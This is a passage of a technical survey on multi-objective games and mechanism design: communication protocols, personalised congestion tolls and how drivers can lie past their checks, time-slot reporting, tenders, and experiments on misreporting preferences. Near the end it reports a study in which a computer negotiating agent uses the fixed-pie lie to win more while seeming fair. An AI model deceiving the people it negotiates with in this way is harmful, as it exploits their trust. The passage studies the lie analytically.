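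An announcement like this can help even though it doesn't reveal the weights. The two travellers with weights of 0.6 and 0.7 could both end up taking the train because neither wants to pay for a taxi alone. If one commits to a taxi, the other will share it and both gain. X can't get the same result with Y, because Y takes the train whatever X announces.

The protocols differ in how freely players can exploit each other's announcements. Under the two cooperative protocols, a player must use the same strategy as leader and follower. A follower who learns to take advantage of the leader must therefore announce that strategy when it leads, and the other player can then respond to it. Under the self-interested protocol, each player learns one strategy for leading and a separate response to every possible announcement. Any of these protocols can be extended so that the leader also learns whether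 to make an announcement.

Ropke and colleagues tested the protocols on five games similar to those of 2020, with 5,000 rounds per run and 100 runs. They adjusted some payoffs to make the approximate equilibria exact. Players who didn't communicate usually reached an equilibrium where one existed, but in the two-action game with two equilibria, they mostly reached the one the second player preferred. The order in which the players learned mattered more here than their preferences. While the second player is still choosing at random, "left" brings the first player an average of (2.5, 1.25), a utility of 7.8, and "middle" brings (3, 1.5), a utility of 11.25. The first player therefore settles on "middle" before it can discover that "left" could be worth 17. An observer who inferred the first player's favorite outcome from the final one would be wrong.

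Cooperative announcements sped up learning in the games with equilibria. When leaders announced actions, the pair also reached the first player's favourite equilibrium more often. Announcing probabilities sped up learning about as much but didn't make that equilibrium more common, perhaps because it gives the follower less to coordinate on.

In the games with several equilibria, each self-interested leader committed to its own favourite and the follower went along, so the pair alternated between (4, 1) and (3, 2). The average payoff is (3.5, 1.5), worth 14.5 to the first player and 5.25 to the second, and neither can gain by departing from the pattern. Ropke and colleagues call this a *cyclic Nash equilibrium* and believe it had not appeared in multi-objective games before. It is quite a fair compromise, although neither player knows what the other wants. The alternation didn't always emerge.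 In the game with three equilibria, self-interested players ended up in the poor equilibrium more often than players who didn't communicate, probably because each run now gave them two chances to learn it.

Letting agents stay silent shows when an announcement is worth making. In the games without equilibria, self-interested first players came to announce in about 80% of the rounds they led, and second players in about 20%. The second player already gets its best possible average of (2, 2) without announcing, so a commitment can only make it worse off. The first player gains from announcing early on, while the second is still learning how to respond. Under the cooperative protocol, both players announced about half the time in these games because it made no difference to them.

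In the games with several equilibria, some pairs used silence as a signal. One player always announced and played one equilibrium, while the other player never announced and played the other equilibrium. Many pairs kept whichever habit had worked first.

### Training on everyone's true weights

Later researchers moved from games with two or three actions to environments with many steps, and gave the learners more information. In *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), agents keep their weights private while acting but not while training. The final version appeared in March 2026 in that year's AAAI proceedings.

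Each agent's utility is a weighted sum of its objectives, with weights that depend on what it observes, much as a traveller who is running late cares more about time. During training, a central network receives every agent's observations, actions and true weights, and estimates each agent's expected return vector. The network's *attention layer* learns how strongly each agent's situation affects each of the others. The agents use the return estimates to improve their strategies. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations and weights, without communicating.

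The researchers tested this in nine environments. Five come from an older collection of two-dimensional worlds, to which they added energy use as a second objective, and four come from MOMAland. Over ten training runs, the method had the highest average utility across agents in all nine. It had the best hypervolume, a measure of how good and varied a set of trade-offs is, in six. The table compares the method's average utility with that of two alternatives in four environments.

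| Environment | Attention method | Agents see all weights while acting | Agents know only their own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch an evasive target | 528.1 | 255.9 | 161.0 |
| Escort a moving target | 613.8 | 569.9 | 290.0 |
| Reach a landmark past blockers | −21.1 | −40.6 | −216.6 |
| Chase a faster agent | −15.0 | −57.8 | −145.2 |

The agents in the middle column did worse than those using the attention method, even though they had more information while acting. Extra information can't lower the best achievable result in a team that maximises its total, so at least part of the difference must come from how well each network learned. This makes it hard to tell from the last column how much not knowing others' weights lowers performance.

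Training also requires the agents' true weights, which the survey's planner lacks. A company that owns all the agents can supply them, but rival owners would each have to disclose theirs before training, and the method gives them no reason to. If an agent supplied false weights, the others would learn to respond to preferences it doesn't have. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

### Equilibrium when weights stay hidden

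Li and colleagues support the need for shared weights with a theorem about *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, every agent has a strategy that gives an action for each type it might be, where its type includes its weights. No agent can raise its expected utility by acting differently, given its beliefs about the others' types. According to the theorem, this concept is "inapplicable" if each agent knows only that the others' weights are independent and uniformly distributed.

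That conflicts with the standard theory. John Harsanyi developed his model of such games in the 1960s to handle private types drawn from a distribution that everyone knows. An agent in his model can average over the others' types, so it doesn't need to observe them.

The commuting game provides a counterexample. Suppose two travellers each have a private weight on cost, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each takes a taxi if that weight is below some cutoff c. The other traveller then takes a taxi with probability c, so the expected fare is 20 − 10c. From the earlier formula, a taxi is worth taking for weights below 4/(7 − 2c). In equilibrium this threshold has to equal c, which gives

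2c² − 7c + 4 = 0,

and c is about 0.72. A traveller with X's weight of 0.7 takes a taxi, one with a weight of 0.75 takes the train, and neither would do better by switching. This is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium under exactly the conditions in which the theorem rules one out.

The proof is correct that agent i's beliefs about the others' weights stay uniform whatever i's own weights are. Its one mistake is the inference that i's expected utility doesn't exist because the others' actions are not *measurable* with respect to i's type, meaning roughly that i can't work out what they will do from its own information. That uncertainty is why i needs an expectation, which requires only that the others' actions depend in a well-behaved way on the others' types. The paper's own definition of a strategy guarantees this.

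The same objection would invalidate the paper's positive result. Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when each agent's weights are a continuous function of its private observation. The agents don't see each other's observations in that case either, so by the first proof's reasoning the expected utilities shouldn't exist.

If weights are hidden and independent, an agent can't infer anyone else's type from its own or adapt its action to the weights the others actually have. X might take a taxi hoping to share it and find that Y is on the train. If X had known Y's weight, it would have avoided paying 20. Agents may therefore do better with more information, but they don't need it for an equilibrium to exist.

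The experiments can't establish the stronger claim. Li and colleagues cite the poor results of agents that know only their own weights as support for the theorem, but a learning method can fail to find an equilibrium even when one exists. The weights in those experiments also depended on observations, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

### Checking whether anyone would switch

Li and colleagues report average utility and hypervolume, neither of which shows whether an agent could gain by changing its strategy. Lin, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* that strategies can score well on such measures and still fail against rational opponents. They test directly for profitable changes in strategy.

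Researchers have studied *multi-objective Markov games*, in which agents act over several steps, their actions change the situation, and each receives a vector of rewards. When the weights that agents give their objectives are unknown, they use the *Pareto-Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can improve one of its objectives by changing only its own strategy without worsening another of its objectives. They prove that these are exactly the Nash equilibria when every agent has a linear utility function with positive weights, for some choice of those weights.

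In the commuting game, a taxi is quicker and the train is cheaper whatever the other traveller does, so every combination of choices is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. A planner who wants to predict what X and Y will do still has to find out their weights.

Lin and colleagues' method explores the environment before it receives any weights for the objectives. During exploration, a central learner chooses all the agents' actions, sees all their reward vectors, and steers the agents towards the parts of the environment where its estimates are least certain. Given a set of weights, the learner then calculates a Nash equilibrium of the learned game. With high probability, one round of exploration is enough to give approximate equilibria for every possible set of weights. The exploration needed grows in proportion to the number of joint actions, which rises exponentially with the number of agents. The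 guarantee assumes that the learner can solve each game exactly.

The researchers tested the method in four environments, each with two agents and two objectives. For each of 60 random pairs of weight sets, they searched for the change of strategy that would most benefit each agent. The *Nash gap* is the larger of the two agents' gains, averaged over the pairs, so a smaller gap means a more stable result.

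| Environment | Nash gap, two-phase method | Nash gap, four other methods | Average utility, two-phase method | Average utility, four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 10.5 | 25.5–26.3 | 19.2 | 2.1–4.4 |
| Traffic signals | 7.1 | 13.7–14.2 | 15.0 | 7.7–8.1 |
| Race for resources | 3.1 | 15.5–18.9 | 19.0 | 9.0–13.2 |
| Negotiation | 5.8 | 18.5–20.6 | 77.9 | 59.8–61.9 |

The two-phase method outperforms the others in every environment, but each environment suits it by containing a valuable option that undirected exploration rarely finds, such as a stag in a distant den. The two-phase method reached these options in 30 to 48% of training episodes, while the methods without its exploration bonus reached them in fewer than 0.05%. Its advantage disappeared when the options were easy to reach. The results also aren't fully stable. With the least favourable weights, an agent in the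 negotiation could still gain about 16 by switching strategies, and the true gains could be larger because the search may have missed better changes.

In the negotiation environment, two agents repeatedly demand a low, medium or high share. One objective measures material gain and the other measures the quality of cooperation. An agent that demands little for 12 rounds in a row gives up material gain but builds a reputation, after which low demands lead to partnerships with higher payoffs for both agents. The reputation depends on the agent's demands, not on how it weights the two objectives, so an agent that cares mainly about material gain could also build one. An observer might then overestimate how much that agent values cooperation. In the experiment, though, the planner receives both agents' weights, so nobody has to infer them from the demands.

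A small Nash gap means that an agent gains little by departing from the planner's solution, but the agent might still have gained a lot by giving the planner false weights. Suppose the travellers with weights of 0.6 and 0.7 report honestly and the planner's software returns the equilibrium in which both take the train. If the second traveller reports 0.5 instead, a taxi becomes that traveller's best choice whatever the other does, and the only equilibrium left is the shared taxi. The lie raises the liar's utility from −12.5 to −10. Checking the Nash gap would not detect the lie, because the shared taxi is also an equilibrium at the true weights. The lie also helps the other traveller here, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

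### The missing test of deception

None of these four studies lets an agent report a false utility function or act on one. Rădulescu and colleagues leave estimating a rival's utility function to future work. Their predictive learners account for how their own strategies will change a rival's, so they can steer the rival, but they always pursue their true utility.

Ropke and colleagues rule out lies by making announcements binding. In the two-action game without an equilibrium, where matching actions give a lopsided payoff, a dishonest leader would do well at first. If the leader announces "left", a follower who wants balance answers "right", expecting (2, 2). The leader could then play "right" too and get (0, 4), which is worth 16 to the leader instead of 8. Followers would presumably learn to ignore such announcements, but an experiment with binding announcements can't show how quickly,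 or whether any useful communication would remain.

Misleading behaviour would be just as easy to test. These are the payoffs in game 2 of the 2020 study:

| | Second plays left | Second plays middle |
|---|---|---|
| First plays left | (4, 1) | (1, 2) |
| First plays middle | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |

The first player prefers (4, 1) and the second prefers (3, 2). If the second player acts as though it cared only about the second objective, it always plays "middle", because that is then its best action whatever the first player does. A first player that learns from its opponent's actions will find that "middle" is worth 13 and "left" only 5, and will settle on "middle". The second player then gets 6, whereas honest play might have left it with 4. Once the first player has adapted, the second player loses nothing by pretending, because "middle" is also its best reply under its true preferences.

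The first player can't use a similar lie. When the second plays "middle", the first gets (1, 2) from "left" and (3, 2) from "middle", so nobody who wants more of both payoffs would always play "left". Better opponent modelling wouldn't protect the first player from the second's pretence. A learner that estimates only its opponent's actions and how they are changing would correctly predict "middle" and give in sooner.

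## Simulations: tolls and tenders that must cope with private preferences

One simulation study, *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences* (Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2020), does let agents lie about their preferences. Its agents are drivers, who trade travel time against money at rates that only they know. A city that wants to reduce congestion with tolls needs to predict how drivers will respond, so it can either ask for these rates or try to manage without them. The study's method, Generalised Toll-based Q-learning, asks drivers for their preferences, calculates a personal toll from each answer, and penalises drivers whose behaviour doesn't fit what they reported.

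### A personal toll for each driver

Every simulated driver makes the same journey each day and learns by trial and error which route is cheapest. A driver with a weight of η on money judges a road by

(1 − η)f + ητ − ρ,

where f is the travel time, τ the toll and ρ a refund. The weight η plays the same role as the commuters' weight on cost, so utility is linear.

Drivers who consider only their own costs ignore the delay they cause to others. The traditional remedy is a *marginal-cost toll*. If x vehicles use a road, one more vehicle delays each of them by f′(x), so the toll is m = x·f′(x). This toll produces the traffic pattern with the lowest average travel time when all drivers give the same relative weight to time and money, but generally not when their weights differ.

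Ramos and colleagues therefore charge each driver

τ = m/η + f.

Substituting this into the driver's cost gives (1 − η)f + η(m/η + f) = f + m. The weight η cancels, so all drivers compare roads in the same way.

Suppose X and Y, with weights of 0.7 and 0.95, now drive. The main road takes 20 units of time and has a marginal-cost toll of 10. The back road takes 32 and never gets congested, so its marginal-cost toll is zero. On the main road X pays 34.3 and Y pays 30.5, but each perceives a total cost of 30, compared with 32 on the back road, so both take the main road. Drivers who care less about money pay more, and one with a weight of 0.1 would pay 120.

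To avoid collecting far more than it needs, the city can refund a fixed share of the revenue, split equally among all drivers with the same origin and destination. These drivers receive the same amount whichever route they take, so the refund gives them no reason to change routes.

Ramos and colleagues prove that if all drivers use this learning method, average travel time converges to its minimum. The proof assumes that traffic is static and that travel time on a road is a simple polynomial function of its traffic. It also requires drivers to experiment less and less over time and tolls to be based on true weights.

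### Lies that pass the check

The toll falls as the reported weight rises, so drivers have a reason to exaggerate how much they care about money. If X reports η̂ instead of 0.7, X's perceived cost becomes f + (0.7/η̂)m. By claiming a weight of 1, X reduces the main-road toll from 34.3 to 30 and the perceived cost from 30 to 27.

To prevent this, the system periodically counts how often each driver failed to take the route that should have been best at the reported weight. It allows a limited number of mismatches because drivers need to experiment. Drivers who exceed the limit pay a penalty equal to the total marginal-cost tolls on the routes they took that period, and then report again. A lie saves m(1 − η/η̂) per trip, which is always less than m, so the penalty outweighs the gain. Ramos and colleagues conclude that their method enforces truthful reporting.

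(The formula for the limit seems to contain a slip. With checks every 100 days and 1% experimentation, the suggested allowance tolerates 100 mismatches in 100 days, so nobody could exceed it. Dividing the allowance for random variation by 100 gives a limit of about two.)

Their conclusion doesn't hold, because the check misses some liars. The system calculates the toll from the reported weight, so a driver who really had that weight would perceive a cost of f + m. The check therefore tests whether the driver took the route with the lowest f + m, which is the same route whatever weight the driver reported. X can claim a weight of 1, keep taking the main road and save 3 a day without causing a mismatch.

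X gains from this lie even when everyone else is honest, so honesty is neither a dominant strategy nor an equilibrium. It doesn't become optimal in the limit either, because a stricter check still can't catch a driver who always takes the expected route. The refund changes this only when very few drivers share an origin and destination, because X's lower toll then noticeably reduces X's own refund.

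The check does deter drivers from lying and then taking the wrong route. Suppose the marginal-cost toll on the main road rises to 14 while the travel time stays at 20. Then f + m on the main road is 34, more than the cost of 32 on the back road, so the city wants X on the back road. X has claimed a weight of 1 but perceives a cost of only 29.8 on the main road, and so would save 2.2 by taking it. If the check catches X there, the penalty is 14 for each trip, far more than the saving.

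So the penalty can keep traffic flowing well even when the reports are false, but the city doesn't learn the drivers' weights. It can't infer them from routes either, because the tolls are designed to make drivers with different weights choose alike. A city that can fine drivers for leaving a prescribed route could produce the same traffic flow without asking about their preferences.

### What the simulated cities show

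Ramos and colleagues tested the method on 15 road networks with between 1,700 and 360,600 drivers. Three of the networks represent real places (Anaheim, Eastern Massachusetts and Sioux Falls). The researchers ran each simulation for 10,000 simulated days, repeated it 30 times and reported the best parameter settings. They compared the method with their earlier learning method, which ignores differences between drivers, and with a centralised tolling scheme. The table gives average travel time as a multiple of the minimum when the city refunds nothing.

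| Distribution of drivers' weights | Personal tolls | Earlier learning method | Centralised tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal around 0.5, spread 0.1 | 1.002 | 1.003 | 1.004 |
| Normal around 0.5, spread 0.5 | 1.002 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.002 | 1.020 | 1.020 |

Personal tolls keep travel time near the minimum however much drivers differ. But the alternatives are only about 2% above it even with the widest spread of weights, so knowing drivers' preferences helps little on these networks. In Sioux Falls with uniform weights and half the revenue refunded, the earlier method even came slightly closer to the minimum than personal tolls did, at 1.009 against 1.010.

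In a separate test, drivers began by misreporting their weights. With no refund and the check off, average travel time rose from 0.5% above the minimum to between 0.7% and 0.9%. With the check on, it returned to 0.5%. The simulated drivers moved their reports towards the truth as they received penalties, so this test didn't include anyone who lied and took the expected route. Such drivers wouldn't have raised the average travel time anyway, because they cause no extra congestion. Ramos and colleagues leave other ways of misreporting to future work.

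### Reporting a time slot

Personal tolls encourage drivers to lie because two drivers on the same road pay different amounts depending on what they reported. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (Sakai and Kawase, 2026) studies a toll that depends only on when a vehicle passes. An operator controls when each automated vehicle goes through a bottleneck, such as the entrance to a managed lane. Each vehicle has a private preferred arrival time, and the inconvenience grows the further its actual arrival is from that time.

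VCG payments would make exact reports truthful, but the operator would have to calculate a separate charge for every vehicle. Sakai and Kawase instead let each vehicle choose from a menu of time slots of width Δ. The operator treats the middle of the chosen slot as the preferred time, finds the schedule with the least total inconvenience, and randomly orders vehicles that chose the same slot. The toll at each moment equals the value of a little more capacity at that moment.

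If a vehicle's true preferred time is the middle of its slot, its inconvenience plus its toll is the same at every time the operator might schedule it, because the toll rises by exactly as much as the inconvenience falls. Other vehicles in the slot prefer times up to Δ/2 away from the middle. For them, each minute of movement reduces this total by at most an amount proportional to Δ, and the passage times for the next slot are only a distance proportional to Δ away. The gain from choosing the wrong slot is therefore at most proportional to Δ², so halving the slot width cuts this bound to a quarter.

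The proof covers slots up to a certain width. It requires demand to vary smoothly and peak at less than twice the bottleneck's capacity, and it limits how unevenly inconvenience can curve. The efficiency lost by using slots instead of exact times also shrinks with Δ², under weaker conditions.

Sakai and Kawase simulated 720 vehicles passing at 1.5 a minute. Demand peaked at almost 2.7 times capacity, which is outside the range the proof covers, but the quadratic pattern still held.

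| Slot width | Largest gain from misreporting, relative to average cost | Extra inconvenience, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | Below 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 15 minutes | Below 1% | 1.5% |

Without the toll, narrower slots don't remove the reason to lie. The 720 vehicles need 480 minutes to get through, but their preferred times span only 360. The operator schedules them in order of preferred time, so either the first vehicle passes at least an hour early or the last passes at least an hour late. Reporting a different preference could get that vehicle a better time, however narrow the slots are. Sakai and Kawase prove that when the bottleneck is congested, the largest possible gain from lying stays above a fixed amount as Δ shrinks to zero.

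The operator therefore needs the toll to get honest reports, which is an unusual purpose for a toll. It already controls the vehicles, so it doesn't need one to steer them. Having many vehicles doesn't remove this need, because a vehicle's report determines its own place in the schedule even though one vehicle hardly affects the schedule as a whole.

The guarantee applies only to vehicles that are too small to influence the toll. With a finite number of vehicles, each has a slight influence, and exact truthfulness would require personal payments like those of VCG. The vehicles also differ only in their preferred arrival times. A given delay is equally inconvenient for all of them, and money is worth the same to each, so the result doesn't show how to elicit a weight like X's. Sakai and Kawase suggest allowing the value of time to differ as an extension.

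### Tolls set from traffic counts

A city can also set tolls without asking drivers to report their preferences. In *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences*, Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider roads with fixed travel times and capacities. Each driver has a private destination and value of time. Drivers convert travel time to money, add the tolls, and take the route with the lowest total, or stay at home if every route costs too much. The city sees only how many vehicles use each road.

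The city starts with all tolls at zero and updates them after each day by the rule

τ_new = max(0, τ − γ(c − x)),

where c is the road's capacity, x is the number of vehicles that used it and γ is a small step size. The toll rises if the road was too full and falls if it had room to spare.

Suppose the main road has room for one vehicle and saves 20 units of time over the alternative. X would pay up to 8.57 for that saving and Y up to 1.05. Both drivers use the main road at first, so with γ = 0.1 the toll rises by 0.1 a day. On day 12 it reaches 1.10 and Y switches to the other road. Traffic now equals capacity, so the toll stops rising. The driver who values the main road most gets it, as under VCG. The city can tell that one driver values the saving at a little over 1 and the other at more than that, but not which driver is which or how much more the second would pay.

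This works because the tolls act as prices for scarce road space. If no road exceeds its capacity and every road with spare capacity is toll-free, drivers' own choices minimise the total cost of travel, with each driver's time weighted by its value in money. Jalota and colleagues show that their rule moves tolls towards such prices. Their objective gives more weight to the time of drivers who would pay more to save it, whereas Ramos and colleagues count everyone's time equally.

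Jalota and colleagues compare the rule with a planner who knows every driver's destination and value of time each day. Over T days, with γ set to 1/√T, the expected extra cost is at most proportional to √T, and so is the total by which traffic exceeds capacity. The bounds on the daily averages therefore halve when the period is four times as long. Both measures matter because a city could keep drivers' travel costs low by charging nothing and letting traffic exceed capacity. No algorithm can guarantee that the extra cost grows more slowly than √T, since the number of people who need a road varies by chance.

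The guarantee assumes that destinations and values of time are drawn independently each day from the same unknown distribution. Drivers may have different typical values of time, but the distribution can't drift as a city grows or the seasons change. The guarantee also assumes that drivers respond only to the current day's tolls. A regular commuter could stay off a road to make it cheaper later, but one absence lowers the next toll by only γ.

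Jalota and colleagues also simulated traffic in Sioux Falls, with drivers who valued their time at between about $5 and $100 an hour. They report that their method led to less extra cost, less crowding and lower total travel time than several alternatives, including fixed tolls based on drivers' average values of time. In this setting, a city could do better by responding to traffic than by relying on partial knowledge of preferences.

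### When tolls make congestion worse

The choice of toll matters more when the city can't adjust it in response to traffic across the network. Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, study the case where each road's toll is a fixed function of the traffic on that road and how that traffic affects its travel time, as with marginal-cost tolls. The city knows neither the network's layout nor how sensitive drivers are to tolls.

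In one example, two units of traffic cross a town by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, where travel time equals the amount of traffic, and a wide road that always takes 1. An instant shortcut connects the narrow roads, so drivers can use both and avoid the wide ones. A bypass takes 3. Without tolls, half the traffic takes each ordinary route and everyone arrives in 2, so total travel time is 4.

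The city then charges marginal-cost tolls on the narrow roads. Half the drivers don't care about money, and they can take the shortcut and use both narrow roads, which still gets them there in 2. For the other half, an ordinary route now costs 2 in time and 1 in tolls. This is no better than the bypass, so they may take the bypass. Total travel time rises from 4 to 5. (The drivers on the bypass are indifferent in this version. In their general proof, Brown and Marden adjust the numbers so that those drivers strictly prefer it.)

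The theorem shows that any toll of this kind that improves the worst-case result over all possible networks must increase congestion on some network for some group of drivers. It assumes that some drivers' sensitivity can be arbitrarily close to zero. Congestion here means total travel time, so the theorem doesn't show that the tolls make drivers worse off by their own standards.

Other tolls can avoid this problem. If the city knows the network, the amount of traffic and drivers' sensitivities exactly, it can calculate fixed tolls that minimise total travel time. Ramos and colleagues' personal tolls would correct for differences in sensitivity if drivers reported honestly, but drivers who hardly care about money would have to pay enormous amounts. The theorem doesn't cover Jalota and colleagues' tolls because those tolls depend on past traffic. Their model also uses fixed travel times and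 a different objective.

Brown and Marden identify an exception for networks whose alternative routes share no roads, such as the main road and back road that X and Y choose between. On these networks, marginal-cost tolls never increase total travel time as long as the city scales them down to suit the most sensitive driver. A driver's sensitivity is the weight on money divided by the weight on time, which is 2.3 for X and 19 for Y. The city would therefore have to divide the standard toll by 19. Y would then respond as if to the full toll, but X would respond as if to 12% of it, so the scaled-down tolls may do little to reduce congestion.

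The city can do better on these networks by also charging for travel time. If it charges k(f + m) on each road, a driver with sensitivity s chooses routes as though the cost were f + [sk/(1 + sk)]m. With k = 10, the bracketed factor is 0.96 for X and 0.995 for Y, so they choose routes almost identically without reporting their preferences. But the toll on the main road in the earlier example would be 300. Tolls this high would be hard to introduce even if the city refunded the money.

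### Tendering road works

When a road authority hires contractors for maintenance, it has to find out their costs, which only the contractors know. Joris Scharpff and colleagues studied this problem in 2013, in a setting where jobs may overrun and where working on several roads at once can delay traffic much more than doing the same work at different times. They combined planning under uncertainty with payments like those of the dynamic pivot mechanism, which give each contractor a reason to report its costs honestly as long as the others do.

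The honest reporting applies to costs, not preferences. The authority decides how much weight to put on traffic hindrance, and contractors care only about their profit. The mechanism has no step for asking drivers how much they mind delays or checking whether the authority's weight reflects their views.

A simple tender shows why the timing of that decision matters. Contractor A can do a job by day at a cost of 8 and a hindrance of 10. Contractor B can do it at night at a cost of 12 and a hindrance of 4. Suppose the authority minimises cost plus h times hindrance and pays the winner the most it could have asked for and still won. If h = 0.5, A's total is 13 and B's is 14, so A wins and receives 9. If h = 1, the totals are 18 and 16, so B wins and receives 14. For any fixed h, neither contractor can gain by lying, as in Che's auction.

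An authority may prefer to see what quieter works would cost before choosing h. Suppose it sets h to 1 if the night bid is at most 3 higher than the day bid, and to 0.5 otherwise. With honest bids the difference is 4, so h is 0.5 and A wins. If B bids 11 instead of 12, the authority raises h to 1, gives B the job and pays 14, so B makes a profit of 2. The authority can prevent this by fixing h before it opens the bids, but then it has to decide how much to value a quiet road without knowing the price.

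## Experiments and field data: do people and language models report truthfully?

To tell whether someone has misreported a preference, a researcher has to know the true one. In the laboratory, the experimenter can assign it, for example by telling a participant that each apple is worth $10 and each orange nothing. In the field, researchers can look for reports that no sensible preference would produce. Studies of both kinds find misreporting when lying benefits the person reporting, and also under mechanisms where honesty is a dominant strategy.

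### Pretending to want the same things

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, analyse a lie about preference weights. In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at $5, while she values each apple at $10 and oranges at nothing. If both are honest, the fairest efficient division gives him three oranges and one apple and her two apples, so each gets $20 of value.

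Suppose she claims that she also likes all fruit equally. It now looks as though one person's gain is always the other's loss, and three pieces each seems fair. She offers him the oranges and keeps the apples. She gets $30 and he gets $15, but he thinks they did equally well.

Gratch and colleagues call this the *fixed-pie lie* because it hides that trading can make both sides better off. The lie is easy to believe because negotiators often assume from the start that the other side's interests are directly opposed to theirs. Bargaining theorists had studied agents who misrepresent how quickly extra amounts of a good lose value to them, whereas this lie is about which goods matter to the liar.

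In the formal model, each negotiator ranks N issues, and the ranks serve as weights from 1 to N. The partner accepts any deal that looks efficient and doesn't appear to give the liar more than the partner gets. If the liar knows the partner's ranking and all issues can be divided in the same way, the best lie is to claim exactly the same ranking.

Suppose a negotiator lies by copying the partner's ranking of five divisible issues, weighted from 5 to 1. The weights add up to 15, and a partner who believes the lie always gets 7.5. The liar gains most when the two true rankings are opposite. Two honest negotiators would then each take their top two issues and half of the middle one, for 9 + 1.5 = 10.5. The liar can instead take all of the three issues the partner values least and three-eighths of the next, for 5 + 4 + 3 + 0.75 = 12.75. Compared with honesty, the liar gains 2.25 and the partner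 loses 3. Gratch and colleagues checked all 14,400 combinations of rankings and found that the lie never did worse than honesty. For divisible issues, it did better unless the two rankings were the same.

A liar who doesn't know the partner's ranking has to ask about it, and people expect some information in return. The simplest approach is to ask which of two things the partner prefers and then claim to agree. But a liar who claims to like apples best may learn later that the partner likes them least, and then has to accept unwanted apples or admit the lie. In simulations with five issues and opposite rankings, lying earned more than honesty after only a few questions. It did best after ten, which is enough to reveal the whole ranking, but honesty earned more at some points in between.

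People also come up with lies of this kind on their own. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied negotiations that included an issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome. Suppose an employer and a new recruit both want the recruit to work in the Chicago office. The recruit can pretend to prefer Boston, then "give way" on Chicago in return for a higher salary. Participants used this strategy in 28% of the laboratory negotiations, and it led to favourable results for them. Some misstated what they wanted. Others kept quiet when their partner offered it, which O'Connor and Carnevale count as misrepresentation by omission. Negotiators' success with the strategy depended more on how high they had set their aims than on how accurately they read the other side.

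### Whether partners notice

Gratch and colleagues tested the fixed-pie lie on 75 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read a scripted conversation about dividing a basket of fruit and imagined being one of the negotiators. The offer was the same in every version, and only the opponent's statements about its own preferences changed.

| Opponent's statements | Accepted the offer | Fairness of offer (out of 5) | Trust in opponent (out of 5) |
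|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| None | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

The honest opponent did badly because participants could see that it was keeping most of the benefit from the trade. The liar took just as much but appeared to take half. Trust hardly differed between the versions, so the opponent got no credit for being honest. The ratings don't measure how often participants detected the lie, and participants were judging an imaginary deal in which they could not question the opponent or make a counteroffer.

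In *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2017) studied negotiations between people and a computer agent. When the agent lied, it won more points and still seemed fair and honest. In a second study, they made the agent push for more. It again gained a lot in the short term but left its opponents dissatisfied, which would matter to anyone who negotiates with the same people again.

In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch compared the model with a large collection of face-to-face negotiations. The model captured how dishonest negotiators won while seeming fair. The liars also gave off signals that their partners might miss but that an algorithm could use to detect them.

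The man with the oranges can also test the woman's claim without an algorithm, by proposing the reverse deal, in which he takes the apples. If she liked all fruit equally, she wouldn't mind. In fact the reverse deal would leave her with fruit she doesn't want, so she has to accept a bad deal or contradict herself. The test gives her statement consequences, much as having to take solo taxis did for X. It can't prove that she is honest, though, because a liar might accept one bad deal to protect a profitable reputation.

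Negotiators may not consider such statements lies. Gratch and colleagues point out that the American Bar Association's code of conduct forbids lawyers from knowingly misrepresenting facts but doesn't treat statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts.

### Misreporting when honesty is best

People misreport their values even in second-price auctions, where they cannot gain by lying as the woman in the fruit example does. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with results from several laboratory experiments. In one of these, published by John Kagel and Dan Levin in 1993, 67% of bids were above the bidder's true value, 27% were at it and 6% were below. Bidding 35 instead of 30 for an item worth 30 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 30 and 35, in which case the bidder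 wins the item but pays more than it is worth.

Matching procedures offer evidence with higher stakes. In *deferred acceptance*, applicants rank programmes and apply to their first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections. An applicant rejected by their first choice has the same chance at their second as if they had ranked it first, so truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for applicants.

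The United States matches new doctors to hospitals in this way. In a survey by the economist Alex Rees-Jones, 17% of medical students said they had not ranked programmes in their true order of preference. Such answers are hard to interpret because students may forget or understand the question differently. Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek therefore recruited 1,714 students who had just been through the match and gave them an artificial version with money at stake. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) reports that 23% submitted untruthful rankings, even though the experiment used the same algorithm.

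Two other markets provide unusually clear field evidence because applicants rank combinations of a degree programme and a scholarship. Some applicants for graduate psychology degrees in Israel and undergraduate degrees in Hungary rank a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, even though the scholarship can be worth thousands of euros. The two options are equal on every objective except money, so the one with the scholarship dominates. Researchers can therefore identify the error without knowing how anyone weighs money against the quality of a course.

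This method detects mistakes only when one option dominates the other. It misses an applicant who ranks a cheaper programme and a more prestigious one in the wrong order, because some set of weights on cost and prestige justifies either order. The number of misreports it finds is therefore a lower bound on the true number. An observer who took the rankings at face value would also wrongly conclude, for example, that some students dislike free money.

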